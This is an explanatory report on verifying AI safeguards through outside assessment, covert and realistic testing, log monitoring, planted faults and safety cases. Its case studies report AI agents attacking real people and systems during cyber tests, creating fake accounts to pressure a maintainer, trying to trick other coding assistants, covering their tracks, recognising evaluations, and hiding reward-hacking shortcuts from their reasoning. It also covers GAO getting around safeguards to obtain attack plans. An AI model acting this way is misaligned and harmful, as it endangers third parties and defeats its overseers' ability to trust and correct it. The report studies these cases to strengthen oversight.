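The software industry has a partial solution. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports of security flaws, contacts the companies affected and normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the flaw is fixed. A similar body for AI could score a jailbreak's severity and hold the developer to a deadline. It would need to publish less detail, because jailbreaks are easy to copy. Most customers would need only a notice that a named model's biology safeguard failed on a certain date, with a severity score but without the jailbreak prompt.

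### Reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what assessors see and publish. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious people, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Competitors also read assessors' reports, and some assessors have ties to competitors. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, so OpenAI has good reason to limit what Goodfire's staff can copy.

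But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and the same redaction can serve both purposes. An agreement can at least limit the grounds for redaction to a short list, such as attack methods and trade secrets, and require the assessor to state which ground applied. If the two sides disagree about whether a passage qualifies, someone other than the developer should decide.

Security is a stronger argument against handing over data than against letting people look at it. An organisation that holds confidential material from several leading developers is an attractive target, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict agreement. An embedded team can also work this way, because its members read the material on the company's machines.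 But the company can then see what they open, so an assessor that suspects concealment should be able to ask for records in bulk to avoid revealing which one it wants.

The shortage of qualified assessors may be the hardest limit to overcome. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Hugging Face is a possible evaluator for Anthropic.) Anthropic's first requirement is also expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong. Few organisations meet it. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a problem, both companies' assessments may miss it.

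More money could relieve the shortage of assessors only slowly. If five developers each paid $20 million a year into a central pool, it could employ 200 assessors at $500,000 each. But there may not be 200 people with the right skills who don't already work for a developer, and anyone hired from a developer may still be loyal to it. The consortia that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which several organisations combine their specialists, would make better use of the people available.

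Random assignment could start before then. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms to draw from, but random assignment works with far fewer. OpenAI already has agreements with four assessors. Someone outside the company could randomly choose one with the right skills to attack the biology safeguards on its next model, and another of the four could then re-run 20% of the attacks.

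## Testing a party that has reason to look safe

An independent, well-paid assessor can measure everything correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the system behaves better during the test than at other times. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that passed their laboratory tests but released far more pollution on the road than the law allowed.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the United States, the cars could emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. In the official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. Because the schedule is fixed, results can be compared between cars, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

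In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained how Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering was a useful signal because official tests were run on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. If the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. Otherwise it switched to a road setting that made them much less effective. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

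When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its engineers had realised they couldn't build a diesel that met the emissions limit and sold well in America. Some of the cars later began to break down. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system, so they added a steering-wheel check to help the software tell tests from normal driving.

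The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, discovered the gap between laboratory and road emissions while hoping to show European regulators how clean American diesels were. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three of the cars on ordinary roads with a portable analyser in the back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, or up to about 2.5 grams per mile, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit on rollers in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes. It served as a control, showing that the analyser worked and that a diesel could be clean on the road.

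These results, from road tests of three cars, were published in May 2014 and started an investigation, but they didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that December. California's regulator then tested repaired cars, still found high emissions on the road, and established that none of the company's explanations fitted the measurements. Volkswagen didn't admit cheating until September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next year's diesels for sale. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

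### When a test supports a claim about use

A test supports a claim about ordinary use only if the tested party cannot tell it is being tested, or can tell but doesn't behave differently. Most physical products meet this condition without any effort from the tester. A security chip that leaks its key through electromagnetic emissions does so whether or not a laboratory is measuring them.

The cost of breaking the condition is easy to calculate. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share q of real tasks. It recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those, but handles the other tests like real tasks. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only q(1 − r) of their tests. If they run n tests and see none, the 95% upper bound on misbehaviour in real use is roughly

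q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r))

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on q is 0.3% if the system recognises none of them as tests, 3% if it recognises 90%, and 30% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the clean results put no limit on q, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

Testers therefore need a rough estimate of r, which is hard to get from a party that gains by passing. They can avoid this problem as the West Virginia engineers did, by taking a measurement the tested party doesn't expect and comparing it with the official one.

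### What a company can change around a test

A developer can break the condition without writing a defeat device or lying. Suppose that in March, when a red team tests the weapons filter, it gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above 40. An attack that lowers scores by 15 points turns a dangerous request from 62 into 47, and the filter still blocks it. In April, customers complain about false alarms, and the developer raises the threshold to 55. The same attack now works, but the developer can still truthfully report the March result. The claim about the weapons filter prevents this because it expires as soon as the filter changes.

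A developer can also send testers a version that no customer will get. When Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it reported second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between anonymous answers. Meta mentioned in the announcement that the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. It released a different version, which came 32nd when the leaderboard tested it. The leaderboard measured popularity, and nothing suggests that Meta gave safeguard testers a different version too. But a developer could do that just as easily, because it usually chooses which version an assessor attacks. Even an honest developer may change the safeguards after the last test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

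Test conditions may differ most from actual conditions inside the companies. Staff usually get a new model first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters on public models. Internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, so a copy with fewer safeguards may be able to do more damage than the public one.

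Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents but didn't name any. The companies' own accounts lend this some support. OpenAI's public safeguards were off when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Gioino adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag their activity.

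Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

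Developers have good reason to switch safeguards off in such tests, because a filter that blocks the model's answers also hides what the model can do. But they then need other safeguards, such as a network with no route out, and evidence that those work. A claim about only the public product does not cover the setting in which these attacks took place.

### Real people in a cyber test

AISI's own testing went wrong in July 2026. The institute was measuring what models could do for a hacker. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

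AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model tried to do this through a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and posted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

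During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if AISI had made them up. If the model had simply been mistaken, learning that the targets were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

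With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with 16 additions it still went on attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

This is a serious problem for any assessment that relies on asking a model what it would do. Mythos 5 could have passed an interview about the maintainer and then attacked them. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

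Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards finishing the task, though they had no details of that training.

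### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The researchers then built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model didn't try, they looked in its written reasoning for the reason.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
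| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model were more capable. A report that gave only the scores would not show this difference.

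The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models had become safer or had become better at recognising this kind of test.

By a rough calculation, the second explanation is true only if the models recognised nearly every test. Suppose Mythos 5.1 would attack at Mythos 5's rate of 60% when it took a task to be real, and never when it recognised a test. It would then have to recognise 99.5% of the runs to bring its rate down to 0.3%. The figure for Opus 5 would be 98.3%. Such high recognition is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. But if these models missed even one test in ten, they would have attacked in about 6%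 of runs, so some real improvement seems likely, though its size depends on a recognition rate that nobody can observe directly.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still matter even if it knew that nobody was there, because they broke the rules of the task and a model can be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. A model that was trying to pass would produce a good result, so recognising the simulation should weaken a good result much more than a bad one, though this may seem unfair to the developer.

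### A penalty that hid shortcuts

These findings rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less informative. A passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. In a small training run, separate from any model Google sells, the training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model had been taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task properly.

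Over the run, terms related to such tricks became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of the tricks became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

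Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number also rose by 26%. Someone reading the reasoning would have found about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Shortcuts would have appeared to fall by 10% when they had actually risen by 26%.

One small run can't establish how strong this effect is in a commercial model, but developers should expect it if they penalise a model for writing that it may be in a test. The model might then recognise as many tests as before but say so less often, which would make the recognition rate look reassuringly low. An assessor who relies on written reasoning should ask whether the developer's training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

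### Covert tests of four chatbots

A developer can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), it chose them because they were the four most used platforms, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid.

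GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms it tested produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Two gave information for building and setting off a bomb, and two for attacking the grid. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. It then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

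Developers exempt some red teams from bans, but GAO tested the whole system under the conditions a criminal would face. It obtained the plans it sought despite the suspensions.

Still, the test supports a narrower conclusion than four failures out of four might suggest. It can't be used to rank the companies, because it covered only two platforms per scenario and GAO's results identify them only by letter. The test also preceded Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that later resisted FAR.AI's attacks. It doesn't refute a claim about biological weapons either, since Davies found that getting harmful help in that area took hours rather than minutes.

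The amount of uplift is also uncertain. GAO says the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This would be strong evidence of uplift if a second team with only a search engine had taken weeks or months to produce an equally good plan.

A company may recognise a covert tester by a payment card or a pattern of requests, so testers need ordinary accounts and should change them between tests. Researchers without GAO's official position also risk breaking the terms of service. Even if the company doesn't notice the test, the model may detect that a request is artificial, no matter who sends it.

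### Realistic settings and the version in use

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by making it look more like real work. They can take tasks from actual use, leave in the dull parts and avoid suspicious details, such as a server that holds only one tempting file. This is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. The agent also identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

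Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's July test was connected to the real internet, which made it more realistic than any simulation but also exposed real people to the model's actions. AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right priority, but it may make future tests easier for models to recognise, so results that show no misbehaviour will need more support from other evidence.

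Checking the version in use takes less work. An assessor can send the same unpublished requests to the copy the developer supplied and to the product through an ordinary account. If the supplied copy lets through 10 of 1,000 harmful requests and the product lets through 30, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The assessor should repeat the comparison every few weeks, without notice, to catch any filter loosened since the test.

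A difference proves that the test report no longer describes what customers are using, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since the developer may have updated the product for good reasons. The comparison can't cover internal models, because outsiders can't open accounts on them. Someone with access like that of METR's team at Anthropic would have to run the same requests on the copies that employees use.

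### Real logs and planted faults

Records of actual use avoid the problem of artificial tests because they show what a system did while doing real work. But they are hard to search. When Anthropic looked for cases of Claude breaking into outside systems, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The company found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

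Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, and rediscovering the known incidents was a useful check. But a search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in 20. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

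The reviewer's reliability matters too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in that incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter their reasoning transcripts. Developers should therefore store logs where the agents can't change them, and reviewers should judge what an agent did before reading why it thought the action was acceptable.

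Planted faults can measure how much a monitor misses. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and recording whether the screener notices. A developer could insert made-up transcripts of an agent attacking an outside company into its logs. If it inserted 59 and the monitor found them all, the developer could be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 95% of incidents like those. The developer should also record how long a person takes to act on each alert, which was the weak point at Target.

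The main limitation of planted faults is that people tend to choose ones they already know how to describe, so a monitor can do well on these while missing anything unfamiliar. Someone outside the monitoring team should write the transcripts, and some transcripts should include plausible excuses of the kind Mythos 5 produced. The planted transcripts also have to be rare and look like real incidents. If most alerts are drills, staff may assume the next one is too. Airport screeners learn whether a weapon was real right after they respond, and people who handle AI alerts should learn just as quickly whether an incident was real.

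## Building the argument and keeping it current

Whoever decides whether to release a chatbot may have an audit report, red-team results, an outside assessor's opinion and a search of real logs, but someone still has to work out which of these matter for the decision and what is missing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires contractors to write one and maintain it throughout the contract. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, offshore oil operators had to adopt them after explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people.

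A safety case begins with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. It should also record the reasons for doubting each claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a company it calls RobotCorp. One is that a model may recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. The table marks this doubt as open and serious for the argument that the model can't do harm, but irrelevant to the argument that RobotCorp's controls would stop the model. An open doubt doesn't invalidate the case, but it shows where evidence is needed next.

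Those two arguments are the main ones available to an AI developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the first an inability case and the second a control case. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk, mostly because of an inability argument. Such an argument fails once a model becomes capable enough, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards work.

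### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a control case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk above a set threshold. The developer supports this claim in five steps.

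1. It estimates the risk without the assistant, and then with an unprotected version. Experts judge how many novices try each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time.
2. It measures effort. A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots each member's hours against the number of requests answered. It doesn't ban the testers, because they would then spend too little time looking for jailbreaks. Instead, it adds time to a tester's score for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account.
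3. It converts the hours into delay, and works out how many attackers would give up or get less far.
4. It compares the remaining risk with the threshold, and releases the assistant only if the risk is lower.
5. It keeps the red team working after the release. If the estimate is heading for the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The third step uses two equations. The risk in any situation is

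risk = a × D × (average of p(t) over all attempts)

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. If an attacker with the unprotected assistant needs time t to make their requests, and the safeguards add time E, then

p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t)

Safeguards slow attackers down without making any step of the attack impossible, and many attackers run out of patience. The assistant's contribution to risk is the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place minus the risk with no assistant.

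### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose 60 novices a year try to make a nerve agent, and a successful attack kills 100 people on average. The developer of the weapons filter decides before testing that the chatbot may add at most 5 expected deaths a year. All of these figures are invented. A developer that releases a capable model without setting such a threshold has still accepted some risk, though some readers will find any number unacceptable.

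| Weeks before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the chatbot | With the unprotected chatbot | With the protected chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 36 | 5 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | **1.3** | **21.5** | **4.0** |

The last column comes from the red team. Its members need 6 hours on average to get one answer past the filter, and bans add 2 more. A novice can use 10 answers a week, which take 80 hours, or two working weeks, to get. Each week of useful work therefore takes three weeks in total. Someone who gives up after 12 weeks gets only as far as they would in 4 weeks with the unprotected chatbot, so their chance of success falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. Someone who gives up after 4 weeks does just under seven days of useful work, which the example assumes is too little to succeed. The safeguards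 therefore stop the 40 short attempts and slow the other 20.

The protected chatbot adds 4.0 − 1.3 = 2.7 expected deaths a year, which is below the threshold. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using linear interpolation to estimate the chances for durations between those above.

| Change | Deaths added a year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Ten 36-week attempts instead of five, and five fewer short ones | 4.2 |
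| Twice as many attempts of every length | 5.4 |
| Four hours per answer instead of eight | 6.1 |
| 320 hours to find a technique that then works at no further cost | 7.7 |
| Someone posts such a technique online | 20.2 |

The result depends most on the assumption that every answer continues to take effort. In the fifth row, each attacker takes as long to find the technique as the red team took to get its first 40 answers, yet the added risk nearly triples because later answers take no further effort. This is why Clymer and colleagues plot hours against the number of answers. A report that gives only the time to the first jailbreak, as many do, can't show whether the second answer took another eight hours or ten seconds.

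The calculation also gives the developer a figure to monitor, which is the red team's average time per answer. If that average falls from eight hours to about five, the chatbot reaches the threshold. If it has been dropping by an hour a month and repairs take up to a month, the developer has to start repairs when it reaches six hours. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this link between a measurement and a decision as the purpose of the exercise.

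Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. If getting round the safeguards takes long enough, the second equation can also give an attacker a lower chance of success with the chatbot than without it, which makes the added risk negative. A real attacker would then stop using the chatbot, so the developer should never set the chance of success with the chatbot below the chance without it.

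### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Main evidence | A doubt to record |
|---|---|---|
| All requests go through the filter that the testers attacked | Operating records; the same requests sent to the product and the test copy | A new app or a staff copy may bypass the filter |
| Each answer costs at least eight hours | Attack tests | The testers may have missed a technique that works on every question |
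| The testers tried hard and reported everything | Independent verification | The developer chose the testers and paid them |
| The system behaves in use as it did in the tests | Covert tests and real logs | The model may recognise tests |
| The developer repairs failures within a month | Dates of past repairs; unannounced drills | The next failure may be harder to repair |
| The estimates of attackers are not too low | Expert judgement, recorded before the tests | Failed attempts mostly go unseen |

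Compliance evidence belongs in the first row, where it is strong. Clymer and colleagues support the corresponding claim with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. This doesn't address insiders, such as a sales manager who wants fewer false alarms. The developer's commitments are also poor evidence for a claim that anyone with the logs could check.

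Attack tests put an upper bound on how weak the safeguard can be, just as a search that finds no working attacks puts an upper bound on the share of attacks that work. Independent verification supports the top claim indirectly, by giving readers a reason to trust the records and the tests. The claims also depend on each other. If the logs show that one route into the product skips the filter, an attacker who finds that route avoids the eight hours the red team needed to get past the filter.

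Much of the example depends on expert opinion. It is the only evidence Clymer and colleagues list for several claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the estimates of attackers are cautious. Better evidence may not exist, since nobody can run an experiment on how many people would attempt mass murder. But relying on opinion gives a developer plenty of room to reach the conclusion it already wants.

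### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, probably after a tank overflowed during mid-air refuelling. The aircraft had been judged safe in a safety case finished the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes its finding that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Military Aviation Authority gives some of the errors:

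- The case relied on a system to detect and put out fires in the part of the aircraft where the fire began. No such system existed there.
- It assumed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews used it throughout the flight.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight.
- The contractor's reports left 40% of the hazards open.

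An AI developer could easily make the same kinds of mistake. It might count a classifier as a safeguard for a product the classifier doesn't run on, or describe how people used the model at launch when they now run it for hours with tools. A quick way to catch the first mistake is to send a forbidden request through every route into the system and check the results.

The errors all arose because everyone involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe, since the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they documented that conclusion instead of testing it. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes military safety cases of the time as self-fulfilling prophecies that tended to give customers the answer they wanted. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the case, and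 very few of them knew it existed.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that developers usually write AI safety cases after building the system, so the argument becomes that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe by pointing to design decisions made over years, with tests as one part of the evidence, rather than by saying that test planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case early enough to affect the design, for instance by changing the training so that the model learns less about weapons.

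Feakins and colleagues are right that work on the case should start early, because a case begun a week before launch can hardly lead to anything except an excuse or a delay. But developers can't yet explain a large AI model's behaviour the way engineers explain an engine's, so they will have to rely more on attack tests than Feakins and colleagues would like, however early the work begins.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Little in the track record of safety cases contradicts him. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators, even after decades of use.

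### Counter-evidence and fixed thresholds

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A new name probably wouldn't have achieved much, because a contractor can write a self-serving risk case too.

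The ministry's current standard offers a better remedy by requiring contractors to use methods "capable of detecting counter-evidence", meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. They must also report any counter-evidence they find. In the Nimrod's case, the leak records were counter-evidence. Anyone assigned to disprove the one-in-a-million figure would have asked the maintenance crews and learned quickly that it was wrong.

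The reviewer and the author therefore need different instructions. A developer could pay a second team, with access to the same logs and test results, to write the strongest case that its filter is unsafe. The developer should publish how many doubts that team raised and how many remain open. The Military Aviation Authority warns that organisations often develop the skill of writing safety cases but neglect that of criticising them.

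Fixing the threshold in advance helps as well, but the developer has to fix the inputs too. Suppose the red team's average turns out to be four hours, which puts the added deaths at 6.1 a year. The developer could get back under the threshold of 5 by lowering its estimate of attempts from 60 to 49, and nobody could prove that 49 was wrong. The experts should record their estimates, with a range, before the red team reports. If they later want to change one, they should give a reason unrelated to the red team's result.

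### When evidence expires

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's offices. A safety case that hard to access can't be kept current for an aircraft, let alone for an AI model that its developer changes every few weeks.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes attaching each piece of evidence to a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does. A developer could record the hashes of the model, the filter and its settings on the day of the test. If the product's hashes no longer match, software can block the release until someone decides which tests to repeat. This would catch an unannounced change to a filter's threshold, but it wouldn't show whether the original test was any good.

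Evidence can also become outdated even when every hash stays the same. A newly published attack may cut the time needed to break the safeguards from the red team's eight hours to ten minutes.

A switch to a more capable model behind the same filter is easier to overlook. Attackers may need as long as before to get an answer, so a red-team test of the filter alone will show no difference, but each answer is now more useful to them. If the new model doubled every chance of success in the worked example, the expected deaths with the protected chatbot would rise from 4.0 to 8.0. The chatbot would then add 6.7 deaths a year, well over the threshold.

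| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of what the unprotected model can do, then an attack on the whole system |
| Retrained filter or changed threshold | All known jailbreaks, a fresh attack by people who know about the change, and the count of harmless requests refused |
| Newly published attack | That attack and variations on it, within a day |
| New way to use the model, such as an app or a set of tools | A check that requests go through the filter, then attacks by that route |
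| Fall in the red team's hours per answer | The risk calculation |
| Repair that took longer than planned | The risk calculation, with the actual time |
| Three months without any of these | A shorter attack test by a different team |

Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Staff normally use a new model before customers do, so the need for a new report first arises before launch.

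### After someone reports a jailbreak

The worked example gives a rough limit on how long a public jailbreak can stay open. It raises the added deaths from 2.7 a year to 20.2, so the average for the year reaches 5 after

(5 − 2.7) / (20.2 − 2.7) × 365 ≈ 48 days

If the developer expects two such jailbreaks a year, it has about 24 days to close each. This estimate is crude because it assumes attackers get the full benefit on the first day. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation that accounts for the time an attack takes. With their example figures, the risk passed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which is longer than the one month they allowed for repairs.

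These limits suit attacks that take months to prepare. If a jailbroken model could help someone cause serious harm in a few days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues admit that their approach doesn't yet cover such cases. Some cyberattacks may be that fast. In these cases, the developer has to cut off access first and investigate afterwards.

These deadlines seem reasonable for a chatbot like the one in the example. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer also updates its safeguards every 24 hours and limits corrections to a month. The two deadlines in between are only suggestions.

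| Time since the report | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Reproduces the jailbreak on the live product and blocks it. If it can't, and the technique unblocks a whole class of dangerous answers, it restricts access. |
| 3 days | Searches past conversations for the technique and reviews the accounts that used it. |
| 1 week | Has people who didn't write the repair attack it, and recalculates the risk. |
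| 1 month | Fixes the underlying weakness or keeps the restriction, and updates the safety case. |

Legal deadlines can be shorter. Delaney and colleagues note that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm may not count as an incident under either set of rules.

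Blocking the reported technique, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, is easier than blocking the variations an attacker would try next. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a repair against such variations. The developer makes several edited versions of the jailbreak, gives each to a different member of the red team, and sees how far each one gets before the next update stops it.

A jailbreak found after launch is also evidence against the tests that missed it. The Ministry of Defence treats an accident in service as a possible sign that the engineering process, and not just the product, was inadequate. The developer should find out why its red team missed the technique. If nobody on the team tried that kind of attack, the team's clean results for other kinds of weapon are probably weaker evidence than they seemed.

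### A sample list of validity conditions

A safety case should end with the conditions under which it holds, written so that someone can check each one without rereading the argument. For the weapons filter, the list might be:

- The hashes of the model, the filter and its settings match those recorded at the test.
- Every route into the product goes through the filter. An automated request checks each route hourly.
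- The red team, which is still working, needs at least six hours per answer on average.
- Nobody has published a technique that gets correct answers to more than 5 of the 50 test questions, and the questions are still secret.
- Replacing a banned account takes an attacker at least as long as it did in the test.
- Staff review alerts about weapons within 24 hours, including at weekends.
- The developer has closed every reported jailbreak within its deadline.
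- The experts' estimates of attackers are less than six months old.
- The date is before 1 March.

Each condition needs a named person who checks it and an action that follows if it fails. If either of the first two fails, the product could automatically refuse all chemistry questions until someone restores the filter. For the others, the person who checks should have the authority to restrict access without asking whoever is responsible for sales.

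## What laws, standards and company policies accept as evidence

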